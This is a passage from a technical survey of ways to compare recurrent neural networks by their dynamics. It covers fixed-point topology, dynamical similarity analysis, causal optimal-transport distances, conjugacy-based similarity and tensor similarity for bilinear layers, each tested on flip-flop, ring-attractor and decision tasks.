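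Sussillo and Barak applied their method to a task with three such bits. The network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually 0 but occasionally carries a pulse of 1 or −1. Each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs, so the network has to store eight different memories.

Three separate copies of the neuron above could do this. Each copy has three fixed points, so together they have 27: eight stable points at the corners of a cube, 12 saddles on its edges with one unstable direction each, six saddles on its faces with two, and one point at the centre with three. Sussillo and Barak's trained network of 1,000 neurons had 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and stored the memories, 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. When they gradually strengthened an input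 pulse, the state came closer and closer to a saddle before it crossed to the next memory, which is good evidence that the saddle controls the switch.

Whether the hand-built network and the trained one run the same algorithm depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Both store each memory at a stable fixed point and use saddles as the boundaries, but their complete sets of fixed points differ.

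### Many designs, similar fixed points

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues tested how much a network's design affects its mechanism. They used four architectures: a plain ("vanilla") recurrent network and three with learned gates (the LSTM, the GRU and the simpler UGRNN). They combined these with two nonlinear functions (ReLU and tanh), three sizes from 64 to 256 neurons, and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. Training each of the 96 configurations from 30 random seeds gave 2,880 networks per task.

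The researchers used two tasks besides the flip-flop. In the sine-wave task, a constant input sets the frequency of a wave that the network must produce. In context-dependent integration, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must report the running total of the signal that the cue indicates.

They first compared the networks' representations with SVCCA and used multidimensional scaling to draw a map on which similar networks lie close together. On every task, the networks clustered by architecture and nonlinear function. Linear CKA gave similar results.

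To compare the fixed points of the flip-flop networks, the researchers turned each network into a graph. They started the network 100 times very close to each fixed point and recorded how often it ended up at each of the others. This table of probabilities shows which memories the network has and how they connect, but not where they lie. The tables were very similar across designs. The researchers made comparable graphs for the other tasks.

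| Task | Fixed points in the trained networks | Did their topology vary with design? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-bit flip-flop | Eight stable points, plus saddles | Very little |
| Sine wave | One for each input frequency, slightly unstable and oscillating | No visible pattern |
| Context-dependent integration | An approximate line of points for each cue | With the nonlinear function, but not strongly with architecture |

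If networks are labeled by the topology of their fixed points, SVCCA and linear CKA group them incorrectly on the flip-flop task, because they separate networks that store and switch memories in the same way. SVCCA could also be more sensitive to a network's architecture than to whether it was trained. In one integration-task example, a trained tanh network correlated more strongly with untrained networks, both tanh and ReLU, than with a trained ReLU network.

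The agreement in topology is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The graph comparison only works for networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded those with an unusual number. The discarded networks made up less than 10 per cent of the total but were the most likely to have a different mechanism. On the sine-wave task, the networks have one fixed point per frequency, so their topologies can differ little. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a recent survey, describes fixed-point topology as conserved across networks trained on the same task, but the integration results do not fully support this.

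### How DSA works

Mapping fixed points requires access to the network's update rule, which has to be evaluated at chosen states. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which needs only recorded activity.

DSA begins with delay embedding, which joins each recorded state to the states just before it, so that each time point shows where the network is heading as well as where it is. With 10 recorded dimensions and 75 delays, each time point becomes a list of 750 numbers.

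The next step is to fit a linear model to these lists. DSA keeps the $r$ directions that vary most, rescales them to equal variance, and finds the $r$-by-$r$ matrix $A$ that best predicts each point from the one before:

$$v_{t+1}\approx A\,v_t.$$

A linear rule in the original coordinates cannot describe a network with eight separate stable points. But according to Koopman theory, a nonlinear system becomes linear if one describes it by enough functions of its state, possibly infinitely many. The delayed states are a finite approximation to such a set.

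DSA then compares the two networks' matrices after the best rotation or reflection $C$:

$$d(A_x,A_y)=\min_{C^\top C=I}\lVert A_x-C\,A_y\,C^{-1}\rVert_F.$$

Procrustes distance applies the rotation once because it compares positions. Here each matrix turns a position into a later position, so the change of coordinates has to be applied twice. $C^{-1}$ converts a state into the second network's coordinates, $A_y$ moves it one step forward, and $C$ converts the result back.

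For example, suppose one network's activity shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step along one axis and to 0.5 along another, and a second network has the same two rates with the axes reversed. Swapping the axes makes $d$ equal to 0. If the second network instead shrinks to 0.9 along both axes, no rotation reduces the difference, and $d$ is 0.4. DSA also has an angular version, which runs from 0 to $\pi$.

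Ostrow and colleagues present DSA as a measure of how far two systems are from topological conjugacy. DSA can only approximate this distance, because conjugacy allows any continuous, invertible relabelling of states, while $C$ allows only rotations and reflections.

### Does DSA group networks that share a mechanism?

To test grouping, Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 flip-flop networks with 50 neurons each. They used the same four architectures as the earlier study, varied the nonlinear function, learning rate and seed, and kept only networks that solved the task. They ran all the networks on the same 64 input sequences, reduced each network's activity to 10 dimensions, and applied DSA with 75 delays and $r=100$.

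They then trained a linear classifier to predict a network's architecture or nonlinear function from its distances to other networks. With Procrustes distance, the classifier was highly accurate on both. With DSA, the distances were close to zero and the classifier did little better than guessing. So if the networks do share a mechanism, DSA groups them correctly and Procrustes distance does not. The evidence that they share one comes mainly from Maheswaranathan and colleagues' results and from the cube-shaped paths that the networks' states follow.

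In a smaller experiment, Ostrow and colleagues tested whether DSA needs both the delays and the linear model by comparing a GRU with a vanilla network, both trained on the sine-wave task. The networks scored as highly similar under full DSA, but not under DSA without the delays or under Procrustes distance with or without the delays. The distance between the networks' power spectra, which show how much of the activity occurs at each frequency, was 1.41 on a scale from 0 to $\pi$. The high similarity under DSA therefore reflected more than matching frequencies, although the experiment covered only one pair of networks.

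The most secure label in these experiments belongs to a network that the researchers deformed themselves. A ring attractor is a model of how the brain keeps track of head direction. Its neurons form a ring, and a bump of activity marks the current direction. Ostrow and colleagues simulated a bump moving around the ring at a roughly constant speed, then passed every recorded activation $s$ through the function

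$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s}}.$$

This function is continuous and invertible, so the original and deformed systems are topologically conjugate. As $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 4, the bump narrowed and the ring bent out of its plane. Procrustes distance from the least deformed version changed with $\beta$, while DSA stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with DSA and three faster variants. All four changed little, while Procrustes distance rose quickly.

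Behrad and colleagues also warn that the result of DSA can depend on $r$. A value that is too small loses information about the dynamics, and one that is too large adds spurious patterns to the comparison.

### When is a point fixed?

Labels for trained networks are less certain than the label for the deformed ring, partly because researchers must decide what counts as a fixed point. Maheswaranathan and colleagues include points where the network's state changes very slowly compared with the timescale of the task. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) objects that researchers choose the speed threshold subjectively, and that a linear approximation is valid only close to a true fixed point.

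The one-neuron network's label can depend on the search threshold. With a constant input of $u=0.52$, the network has three fixed points. With $u=0.54$, the negative stable point and the unstable point have merged and disappeared, but the state still moves by less than 0.004 per step near −0.71 and takes about 40 steps to get from −0.96 to a positive value. In a 20-step task, either network could therefore store the fact that its state had been negative. A strict threshold would give the two networks different labels, while a loose one would classify both as having a stored memory.

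Continuous attractors are a harder case. In a continuous attractor, every point along a line, ring or surface is a fixed point, which lets a network store a quantity such as a running total or a direction. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two neurons. With a variable weight $w$, its equations are

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+[1-wx_2]_+,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_2+[1-wx_1]_+,$$

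where a dot means the rate of change and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with 0. If $w$ is exactly 1, every point with $x_1+x_2=1$ and no negative activity is a fixed point, so the network can store any difference $x_1-x_2$ from −1 to 1. If $w$ is slightly off, the stored difference grows or shrinks at the rate $w-1$.

| $w$ | Fixed points | Stored difference of 0.40 after 10 time units |
|---|---|---|
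| 0.99 | One stable point | 0.36 |
| 1 | A continuous line | 0.40 |
| 1.01 | Two stable points and a saddle | 0.44 |

Networks with $w$ equal to 1, 1 per cent below it and 1 per cent above it have three different topologies, but they behave in nearly the same way over a short task. Training is very unlikely to make $w$ exactly 1, so a trained network will almost never contain a true continuous attractor.

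Ring attractors break up in the same way. Ságodi and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a six-neuron ring, which left between 2 and 12 fixed points. The number depended on the direction of the weight change and stayed the same over a range of sizes of that change. But if the change is small and the original ring attracted nearby states strongly enough, a known theorem guarantees that a closed curve survives near the original ring. The state still moves quickly onto this curve, then drifts slowly along it.

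Sussillo and Barak had seen something similar in a network trained to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires storing two numbers. The network had a surface of slow points containing only two true fixed points. After they added a little noise to its weights, the slow points moved faster and the stored values drifted, but the mean squared error was still below 0.01 on average.

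Ságodi and colleagues also trained networks with several architectures to track head direction or remember a position on a circle. All the solutions had a slow ring, but the number of fixed points on it varied, and a few networks had slow cycles instead. Networks that performed equally well over the length of the training task could have very different errors when they ran for longer. A label for such networks should therefore name the slow ring and state how long it has to hold a value.

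*Dynamical Archetype Analysis* (Ságodi and Park, 2025) reports that DSA did not clearly match an approximate ring attractor to an exact one. This is a grouping error if networks with a slow ring should be grouped together, but not if only topologically conjugate networks should be, because the two systems are not conjugate.

Flip-flop labels are more robust, because small changes to the weights move well-separated stable points without removing them. Replacing $\tanh(2x)$ with $\tanh(2.1x)$ only moves the stable points from ±0.96 to ±0.97, and all three fixed points remain as long as the multiplier is above 1. This makes the flip-flop a better task than integration or head direction for counting grouping errors.

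### Flip-flop networks with a different mechanism

Even if the labels are correct, the test on 240 networks cannot show that DSA tracks algorithms. All the networks had the same label, so a score that returned 0 for every pair would also have passed. The distances could also be low for a reason that has little to do with how the networks store memories. Between pulses, the activity of a network that solves the flip-flop in the usual way barely changes, so a linear model of that activity will mostly predict no change. Ostrow and colleagues did test whether DSA separates systems with different dynamics, but not on flip-flop networks.

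Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained flip-flop networks that could fill this gap. They trained one network normally, then a second with a penalty that increased if a linear map could predict the first network's activity from the second's. The penalty left out the activity that drives the outputs, which has to be similar in any network that solves the task. They then trained a third network with the same kind of penalty for each of the first two.

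CKA and RSA could not serve as the penalty, because a network could lower either score towards 0 without changing its mechanism. It could do this by keeping the ordinary solution in a small part of its activity and adding large, irrelevant signals to the rest. Both scores would then wrongly separate networks that share a mechanism.

The second network had no stable fixed points at the memory states and relied on oscillations. The third had a fixed point at every corner of the cube, but none was stable. On a map of DSA distances, both networks lay apart from 40 ordinary ones, which differed in seed and in the scale of their starting weights. So networks can solve the flip-flop task without using stable fixed points, and two networks that solve it do not necessarily have a low DSA distance between them.

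But two alternative networks are not much evidence, and their outputs were slightly less accurate than the ordinary network's. The penalty also made their activity hard to match with a linear map, so geometric scores might separate them just as well. A stronger test would train networks with both kinds of solution in each of several architectures, all to the same accuracy. DSA should then give a smaller distance between a GRU and a vanilla network that both use stable fixed points than between two GRUs that store their memories in different ways.

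## Telling recurrent systems apart when their trajectories match

To find out whether a measure misses differences in mechanism, which the 240 flip-flop networks could not show, researchers need systems that work differently, preferably ones whose activity looks the same. Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023) built such systems in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, and later papers on similarity measures have reused them.

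### Three systems with one average trajectory

The systems model a task in which a subject watches noisy evidence for two options and then chooses one. A bistable system has two stable points with an unstable one between them, so its state moves away from the middle and early evidence counts most. A line attractor keeps a running total of the evidence without loss. A leaky system has a single stable point and its state drifts back towards it, so the effect of early evidence gradually fades. Galgali and colleagues tuned the inputs to the line attractor and the leaky system until their average trajectories matched those of the bistable system.

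Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Noisy Neural Population Dynamics Using Optimal Transport Distances*, explain why this is always possible in linear systems. Suppose a single neuron follows the rule

$$x(t)=A\,x(t-1)+b(t)+w(t),$$

where $A$ is the recurrent weight, $b(t)$ is the input and $w(t)$ is random noise that averages to zero. The average state $m(t)$ then follows $m(t)=A\,m(t-1)+b(t)$. For any $A$, one can produce any average trajectory by setting $b(t)=m(t)-A\,m(t-1)$.

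The table shows three such neurons, each starting at 0 and having average states of 1, 2 and 3 over the next three steps.

| | Unstable, $A=1.5$ | Perfect memory, $A=1$ | Leaky, $A=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that give averages of 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| Variance of the state, if the noise has variance 1 | 1, 3.25, 8.31 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1.25, 1.31 |
| Noise variance needed to match the unstable neuron's variances | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2.25, 5.06 | 1, 3, 7.5 |
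| Covariance between the first two steps | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A score computed only from the averages cannot distinguish the three neurons, because their averages are the same. This applies to Procrustes distance and linear CKA, and would apply to DSA if it were given only averages.

Noise makes it possible to tell these systems apart. Two trials with the same input differ only because of noise, and the recurrent weight determines how that difference changes. At each step, the difference grows by half in the unstable neuron, stays the same in the neuron with perfect memory, and halves in the leaky one. The variance of the state therefore depends on $A$ but not on $b(t)$.

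### DSA on the matched systems

Ostrow and colleagues simulated 100 networks of each kind, with random parameters and 200 noisy trajectories. They applied DSA to the individual trajectories, with 100 delays and $r=50$, and Procrustes distance to the averaged trajectories. A linear classifier could identify a network's kind almost perfectly from its DSA distances to other networks, but Procrustes distance did not separate the three kinds.

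The size of the test is unclear. Comparing every pair among 300 networks takes 44,850 comparisons, but Ostrow and colleagues report 5,000 in total, which is about the number of pairs among 100 networks. High classification accuracy shows that the distances contain information about the mechanism, but two networks of the same kind could still be farther apart than two of different kinds.

The comparison is also unequal, because DSA was given the noise and Procrustes distance was not. A geometric measure can pass the same test if given the noise. Stochastic shape distance, an extension of Procrustes distance, compares the average state and the covariance of the noise at each time point after a single rotation. Lipshutz, Nejatbakhsh and Williams (2024), in *Disentangling recurrent neural dynamics with stochastic representational geometry*, used this distance to distinguish recurrent from external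 contributions to noisy dynamics, although it does not explicitly account for time.

### Matching the noise as well

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues made the test harder by tuning the noise too. In the one-neuron example, the noise variances in the third row of the table give all three neurons the same variance at every step. Their averages also match at every step, so the stochastic shape distance between them is zero. The neurons still differ in how their states at different times are related (last row).

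To capture this relationship, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues proposed a causal optimal-transport distance. Optimal transport measures how far one set of random trajectories must move to become another. The causal version pairs the trajectories using only what has happened so far, so it cannot use later noise to explain earlier activity.

For systems with Gaussian noise, the calculation uses a matrix $L$ that shows how noise arriving at each step affects that step and later ones. After tuning, the unstable and leaky neurons have

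$$L_{1.5}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1.5&1&0\\2.25&1.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L_{0.5}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1.73&0\\0.25&0.87&2.74\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries in each row add up to the same variance in both matrices. But the first column shows that the effect of the first random disturbance grows in the unstable neuron and fades in the leaky one. Because the neurons have equal averages, the distance between them is the square root of the summed squared differences between the matrices, which is 2.99. The neuron with perfect memory is 1.90 from the unstable neuron and 1.23 from the leaky one.

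The causal distance also separated the three original systems after Nejatbakhsh and colleagues had matched both their averages and their noise covariances, while Procrustes distance and stochastic shape distance did not. DSA separated them with the best-performing number of delays and rank, but could fail with other settings. This limits its usefulness for networks with unknown mechanisms, because nobody can choose the best-performing settings without knowing which systems should be separated.

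In another of their examples, a small signal matters. One system builds up preparatory activity and then rotates it into a movement signal, while the other has only the movement signal. As the preparatory activity shrank, Procrustes distance and stochastic shape distance approached zero. The causal distance and DSA did not, because early activity in the first system still predicted the later movement.

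The causal distance is not better than DSA in every way. When Nejatbakhsh and colleagues kept a neuron's recurrent weight fixed and changed only its noise level, the causal distance separated the resulting systems and DSA did not. They count this as a limitation of DSA, but if the mechanism is the recurrent rule, a measure should ignore the noise level, as DSA does. The causal distance also allows only rotations and reflections of the state, so it would probably repeat some of the grouping errors found with Procrustes distance on flip-flop networks.

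The distance also needs a lot of data because it requires estimating a covariance matrix, which has 5,000 rows and columns for 50 neurons recorded over 100 time steps. It captures only averages and covariances, which do not fully describe non-Gaussian activity.

### Turning a line into a ring

Ostrow and colleagues also tested whether DSA responds when an attractor changes its topology. They started with a ring attractor in which each neuron connects to others up to $\ell$ places away, then cut the ring by removing $c$ neighbouring neurons. They described the cut by

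$$\alpha=1-\frac{c}{\ell}.$$

The ring is intact at $\alpha=1$, and at any lower value it is a curved line with two ends. The researchers compared each network with the one at $\alpha=0$. The angular version of DSA stayed close to 0 until $\alpha$ reached about 0.9, then jumped to almost $\pi/2$.

The topology changes only at $\alpha=1$, so the jump comes early. Ostrow and colleagues had expected this because their simulations included noise. When the gap is shorter than $\ell$, some connections still span it, and noise or a strong input might push the bump of activity across. A network at $\alpha=0.95$ could then behave like a ring even though it has two ends. Whether DSA is wrong there depends on whether the label describes the network's wiring or what its activity can do.

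Behrad and colleagues repeated the experiment with DSA and their three faster variants, called fastDSA. All four distances rose sharply, this time starting at about $\alpha=0.7$, while Procrustes distance showed no comparable change. The fastDSA variants still detected the change after the researchers added heavy noise to the recorded activity.

The main advantage of fastDSA is speed. It sets the rank automatically, by discarding directions that random noise could explain, and uses quicker methods to search for the best rotation. Ostrow and colleagues report that one DSA comparison takes between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a graphics processor, so comparing all pairs among 300 networks would take at least 16 days. Behrad and colleagues measured fastDSA as about 15 times faster on this test, which would reduce 16 days to about one. For the earlier ring-deformation test, they give two different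 speed-ups, 15 times in the results and 150 times in the discussion.

Their tests also showed that these search methods can cause grouping errors by stopping too early. They generated pairs of matrices that differed only by a rotation or reflection, so the correct distance was always 0. One variant, which lets the alignment drift slightly from an exact rotation during the search, found this distance more often than DSA. The other two variants became much less reliable for matrices larger than 2 by 2. A search that stops too early can therefore report a positive distance even when the systems don't differ.

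Behrad and colleagues also compared fastDSA with a faster method that uses only eigenvalues. They constructed two nonlinear systems with the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, the directions to which the eigenvalues apply. FastDSA separated the systems, while the eigenvalue method had difficulty doing so. They present this as an advantage of fastDSA, but it may have separated systems that should be grouped together. Two linear systems with the same set of distinct eigenvalues are always the same system in different coordinates, because a linear map can turn one set of eigenvectors into the other. The nonlinear terms in these two systems might make them truly different, but the difference in eigenvectors does not establish that.

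### Tests with an expected order

In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) predicted which networks should be more similar than others, rather than labelling them "same" or "different" as in the examples so far. They then compared DSA, linear CKA and a Procrustes-based score.

The first tests used simulated trajectories from the Lorenz equations, three equations whose behaviour can be stable or chaotic. In one test, two copies of a trajectory were given different noise, which was then reduced in two steps. An ideal score would not change. The dissimilarity changed by 0.017 for DSA, 0.039 for Procrustes and 0.045 for CKA. In another test, a second trajectory was mixed into one copy and gradually removed, which should make the dissimilarity fall steadily. A straight line explained 99 per cent of the variance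 for DSA, 97 per cent for Procrustes and 96 per cent for CKA.

These small differences are weak evidence for DSA, because Guilhot and colleagues chose its delay settings to perform well on the same tests, while the other two scores had no settings to tune.

Their test on trained networks used those settings without retuning. The main task was to compare two noisy signals and, after a delay, report which had the lower average. Its parts could be trained separately as three simpler tasks: report the higher signal, report the lower signal, or report the higher signal after a delay. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) had found that networks combine the dynamics of such simple tasks when they learn a compound one.

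Guilhot and colleagues trained 72 recurrent networks on each training schedule, one for every combination of two architectures, three nonlinear functions, two sizes, two learning rates and three batch sizes. Some networks learned the main task directly. Others first learned some or all of the simple tasks, and then the researchers trained only their input weights on the main task. They compared only networks with the same settings, so differences in architecture or size could not explain the result.

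Networks trained directly on the main task should be most similar to fully pretrained networks, less similar to partly pretrained ones, and least similar to untrained ones. Only DSA gave this order. The median DSA dissimilarity from the fully pretrained networks was 0.271 for directly trained networks, 0.341 for partly pretrained ones and 0.600 for untrained ones. CKA and Procrustes found no statistically significant difference between the trained networks and the untrained ones.

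The evidence for the middle of the order is weaker. The difference between partial and full pretraining had a p-value of 0.016 overall, 0.046 for gated networks and 0.22 for plain ones. DSA also distinguished pairs of training schedules that shared none, some or all of their simple tasks, but not pairs with different amounts of partial overlap. The expected order is itself based on how the networks were trained, since nobody mapped the mechanism of each one.

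The results changed when Guilhot and colleagues switched to Mamba, a newer recurrent design called a state space model. Measured by DSA, untrained Mamba networks were no further from directly trained ones than fully pretrained networks were, but CKA and Procrustes both showed highly significant differences. They suggest that Mamba's internal dynamics are rich enough from the start that training mainly changes how the network reads them out. That is plausible, but DSA might instead be missing a change that the other two scores detect. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an independent analysis of the networks.

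### Several solutions to one modular task

A task that networks solve in several ways could provide mechanisms for a separating test without anyone having to design them. *Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic* describes 90 recurrent networks trained to receive three numbers from 0 to 2, one at a time, and report whether their sum is divisible by 3. The networks varied in nonlinear function, response time, noise and random seed. Five of the solutions had clearly different dynamics:

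| Solution | How the network responds to each number |
|---|---|
| Phase code | Shifts the timing of a continuing oscillation |
| Hexagon | Moves clockwise between fixed points arranged in a hexagon |
| Lattice | Moves a set distance and direction across a grid of fixed points |
| Star | Changes a fast oscillation, ending in one of nine clusters of states |
| Line | Moves along a row of attractors |

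In the phase-code network, a given number shifted the oscillation by nearly the same amount no matter when it arrived, so the shifts added up to the running remainder. This network occupied a distinct region on a map of DSA distances.

The map is not enough to determine how often DSA makes errors, because the study describes only a few of the 90 networks in detail and most have no label. The right labels also depend on how specifically each solution is described. The phase code and the hexagon can both be described as adding steps around a circle, although the phase code uses an oscillation and the hexagon uses fixed points. The line might instead store the plain total, from 0 to 6. A tester could label these networks by mapping their fixed points and oscillations, then check whether DSA groups networks with the same solution across different response times and nonlinear functions.

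### Conjugate systems that DSA separates

DSA is only an approximate measure of topological conjugacy, and the approximation can fail even in simple cases. Two systems $f$ and $g$ are conjugate if there is a continuous, invertible relabelling of states $h$, with a continuous inverse, such that

$$h(f(x))=g(h(x)).$$

Running $f$ and then relabelling gives the same state as relabelling and then running $g$.

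For example, $f(x)=x/2$ and $g(x)=x/8$ are conjugate through $h(x)=x^3$. If we start at 2, $f$ gives 1, which $h$ leaves at 1. If we apply $h$ first, we get 8, and $g$ then gives 1 as well. But the best rank-one linear models of the two systems multiply the state by 0.5 and 0.125. In one dimension, the only rotations and reflections are multiplication by 1 or −1, and neither changes these numbers, so the DSA distance is 0.375. Adding delays does not help, because every delayed value is a multiple of the current one.

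The two systems have the same decay rates if we measure enough functions of the state. In the first, $x$ halves at each step, so $x^3$ shrinks to an eighth. In the second, $x$ shrinks to an eighth at each step, so its cube root halves. The two rank-one models capture different rates from this shared set.

*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) argues more generally that a match under rotations and reflections is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. It is not necessary because most relabellings stretch some parts of the state space more than others, so the matrix relating the two systems' measurements is not a rotation or reflection. DSA avoids part of this problem by rescaling its directions to equal variance. If it discards no directions and the systems visit corresponding states, the rescaling turns any linear relabelling into a rotation or reflection. It does not do this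 for a nonlinear relabelling such as $x^3$.

Godara and colleagues use a standard example from mathematics to show that a match is not sufficient for conjugacy. In two systems, each state is an endless sequence of symbols, and each step moves every symbol one place to the left. One system uses two symbols and the other uses three. Their Koopman operators, the infinite linear descriptions that DSA approximates, match exactly under a generalised rotation. However, a sequence stays the same after a one-place shift only if all its symbols are identical. There are two such sequences in the first system and three in the second, so no relabelling can match the systems. A DSA distance of 0 would therefore not guarantee conjugacy even with perfect data, although the example doesn't show how often trained networks produce such coincidences.

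### Searching over relabellings

Godara and colleagues propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which allows only alignments that come from an actual relabelling of states. The user supplies a family of candidate relabellings $h_\theta$. For each candidate, CSA fits a matrix $P_\theta$ that predicts measurements of the relabelled state from measurements of the original one. It then checks whether $P_\theta$ connects the two systems' linear models, $F$ and $G$:

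$$d_{\mathrm{CSA}}=\min_\theta\frac{\lVert P_\theta F-GP_\theta\rVert_F}{\lVert P_\theta\rVert_F}.$$

In the example with $x/2$ and $x/8$, suppose we measure $x$ and $x^3$ in the first system and only the state in the second. Then $F$ has ½ and ⅛ on its diagonal, $G$ is ⅛, and relabelling $x$ as $x^3$ gives $P=(0\;\;1)$. Both $PF$ and $GP$ equal $(0\;\;⅛)$, so the CSA distance is 0.

The first test of CSA on pairs of systems with a known relabelling used ten versions of the logistic map, $f(x)=kx(1-x)$, with $k$ from 2 to 4. This range runs from a single stable point to chaos. The test measured the distances between the versions twice, first with the same set of measurement functions for both members of each pair, then with waves for one member and polynomials for the other. The systems had not changed, so the pattern of distances should have stayed the same. The correlation between the two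 patterns was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA.

Another test used time delays, as DSA normally does. The researchers took two systems whose states move steadily towards ½ and compared each with a relabelled copy of itself. The CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08. The DSA distance, divided by the square root of the rank, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the relabelling became more uneven.

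In every test, Godara and colleagues gave CSA a family that contained the true relabelling. They acknowledge this and describe the tests as a way to isolate the mathematical problem, but nobody comparing two trained networks would have this information. Unlike the original, their time-delay version of DSA did not rescale the directions to equal variance, which may have increased its distances.

The choice of the family of relabellings can determine CSA's result. In the time-delay test, the distance from ½ was multiplied at each step by 0.5 in one system and by 0.8 in the other. These systems are conjugate through a power function, just as $x/2$ and $x/8$ are. But the family in that test contains only wavy distortions of a straight line, so CSA would probably report a difference. If the family were flexible enough to include every useful relabelling, CSA might also find accidental near-matches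 between systems that are not conjugate. Godara and colleagues' time-delay results cover only conjugate pairs, so they cannot show whether CSA avoids these accidental matches.

### Does speed matter?

Conjugacy may not be the right definition of "same computation". Two systems can be conjugate if they approach a stable point at different speeds, but not if their oscillations have different periods. For each pair of systems, the table shows whether they are conjugate and the distance between their simplest exact linear models, aligned as in DSA.

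| Pair of systems | Conjugate? | Distance between linear models |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps 99% or 1% of its value at each step | Yes | 0.98 |
| State keeps 100% or 99.9% of its value at each step | No | 0.001 |
| State moves around a circle in 20 or 21 steps | No | 0.02 |

A system that keeps 99 per cent of its state at each step still has 37 per cent of the original after 100 steps, while one that keeps 1 per cent loses almost all of it in a single step. Only the slower system could accumulate evidence over a trial, yet the two are conjugate. The systems that keep 100 and 99.9 per cent are not conjugate, although they would behave almost identically in a short trial, like the exact and slightly mistuned continuous attractors.

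Orbital equivalence, a looser standard for systems that run in continuous time, allows matching paths to be followed at different speeds. It would treat two oscillations with different periods as equivalent, but also the long and short memories. Guilhot and colleagues mention but did not test diffeomorphic vector field alignment, a similarity measure based on this standard.

Godara and colleagues accept that weaker standards than conjugacy are appropriate for some scientific questions, but they object to treating a DSA distance as evidence about conjugacy. The $x/2$ and $x/8$ example supports their objection. Still, DSA's sensitivity to speed is useful if the label includes how long a network must hold information. For the evidence-accumulation systems, a tester could set a trial length and label two systems as the same if they retain nearly the same share of early evidence at the end. The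 systems that keep 100 and 99.9 per cent per step would then share a label in a 20-step trial, but not in a 2,000-step trial, because the leaky one would have lost 86 per cent of the early evidence by the end.

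## Scores that read weights or intervene on activations

Every score described so far compares recorded activity, so the result depends on which inputs the tester chose and can reflect activity that the network never uses. Tensor similarity compares weights instead, so it needs no inputs. Model Alignment Search tests whether activity matters by moving it from one network into another and checking how the second network behaves.

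### Networks that are polynomials

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues designed tensor similarity for networks whose only nonlinear operation is multiplication. Their basic component is the bilinear layer, which computes two sets of weighted sums of its inputs, multiplies them in pairs, and takes weighted sums of the products:

$$f(x)=D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big).$$

Here $L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each output is a sum of terms such as $3x_1x_2$ or $-x_2^2$, so the layer is a quadratic polynomial. Adding a second bilinear layer raises the degree to four. Attention also becomes polynomial if one replaces softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns.

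A polynomial's coefficients determine its output for every input, so one can compare two networks that compute polynomials by comparing their coefficients. For output $i$, the layer multiplies $x_jx_k$ by $A_{ijk}=\sum_h D_{ih}L_{hj}R_{hk}$. These numbers form a three-way table called the weight tensor.

A plain cosine between two tensors can be misleading. Suppose one layer has a single hidden neuron that gets $x_1$ through $L$ and $x_2$ through $R$, and another layer has the two factors swapped. Both output $x_1x_2$, but their coefficients are

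$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices have no nonzero entries in the same position, so their cosine is 0. Averaging each matrix with its transpose puts ½ in both off-diagonal positions of both matrices, and the cosine becomes 1. This step, called symmetrisation, does not change the output, because $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same number.

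The symmetrised coefficients also determine how well two layers' outputs agree on random inputs. If the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, and the layers have one output each and no constant term, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[f_A(x)f_B(x)]=2\sum_{j,k}A_{jk}B_{jk}+\Big(\sum_jA_{jj}\Big)\Big(\sum_jB_{jj}\Big).$$

Tensor similarity divides this inner product by the square root of the product of each layer's inner product with itself, which gives a cosine between −1 and 1. The functions $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ share no terms, but their score is positive, at 1/3, because neither is ever negative. A score of 1 means that one layer's output is a positive multiple of the other's for every possible input.

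The full tensor of a deep network is too large to write out, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculate the score layer by layer and symmetrise each layer separately. This gives a weaker guarantee, because a low score does not imply different functions, although a score of 1 still implies the same function. For example, by their formula, a network that computes $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ scores 0 against one that computes $(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$, even though both output the product of all four inputs.

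### Tests with known changes

In the first test, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer on photographs of house numbers. They started with the digits 0 to 4 and added one digit at a time up to 9. They then continued training on all ten digits as a control, removed 9 from the training data, and put it back. Tensor similarity clearly separated the stages with 9 from those without it, while CKA on the logits and the cosine between raw weights gave much weaker signals.

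Comparing only the part of the tensor that produces the output for 9 made the pattern clearer. After 9 was removed, the network resembled the networks from before 9 was introduced, and both were nearly unrelated to the networks trained with 9. The network from the control stage still resembled the others trained with 9, so restarting training was not enough to produce the change.

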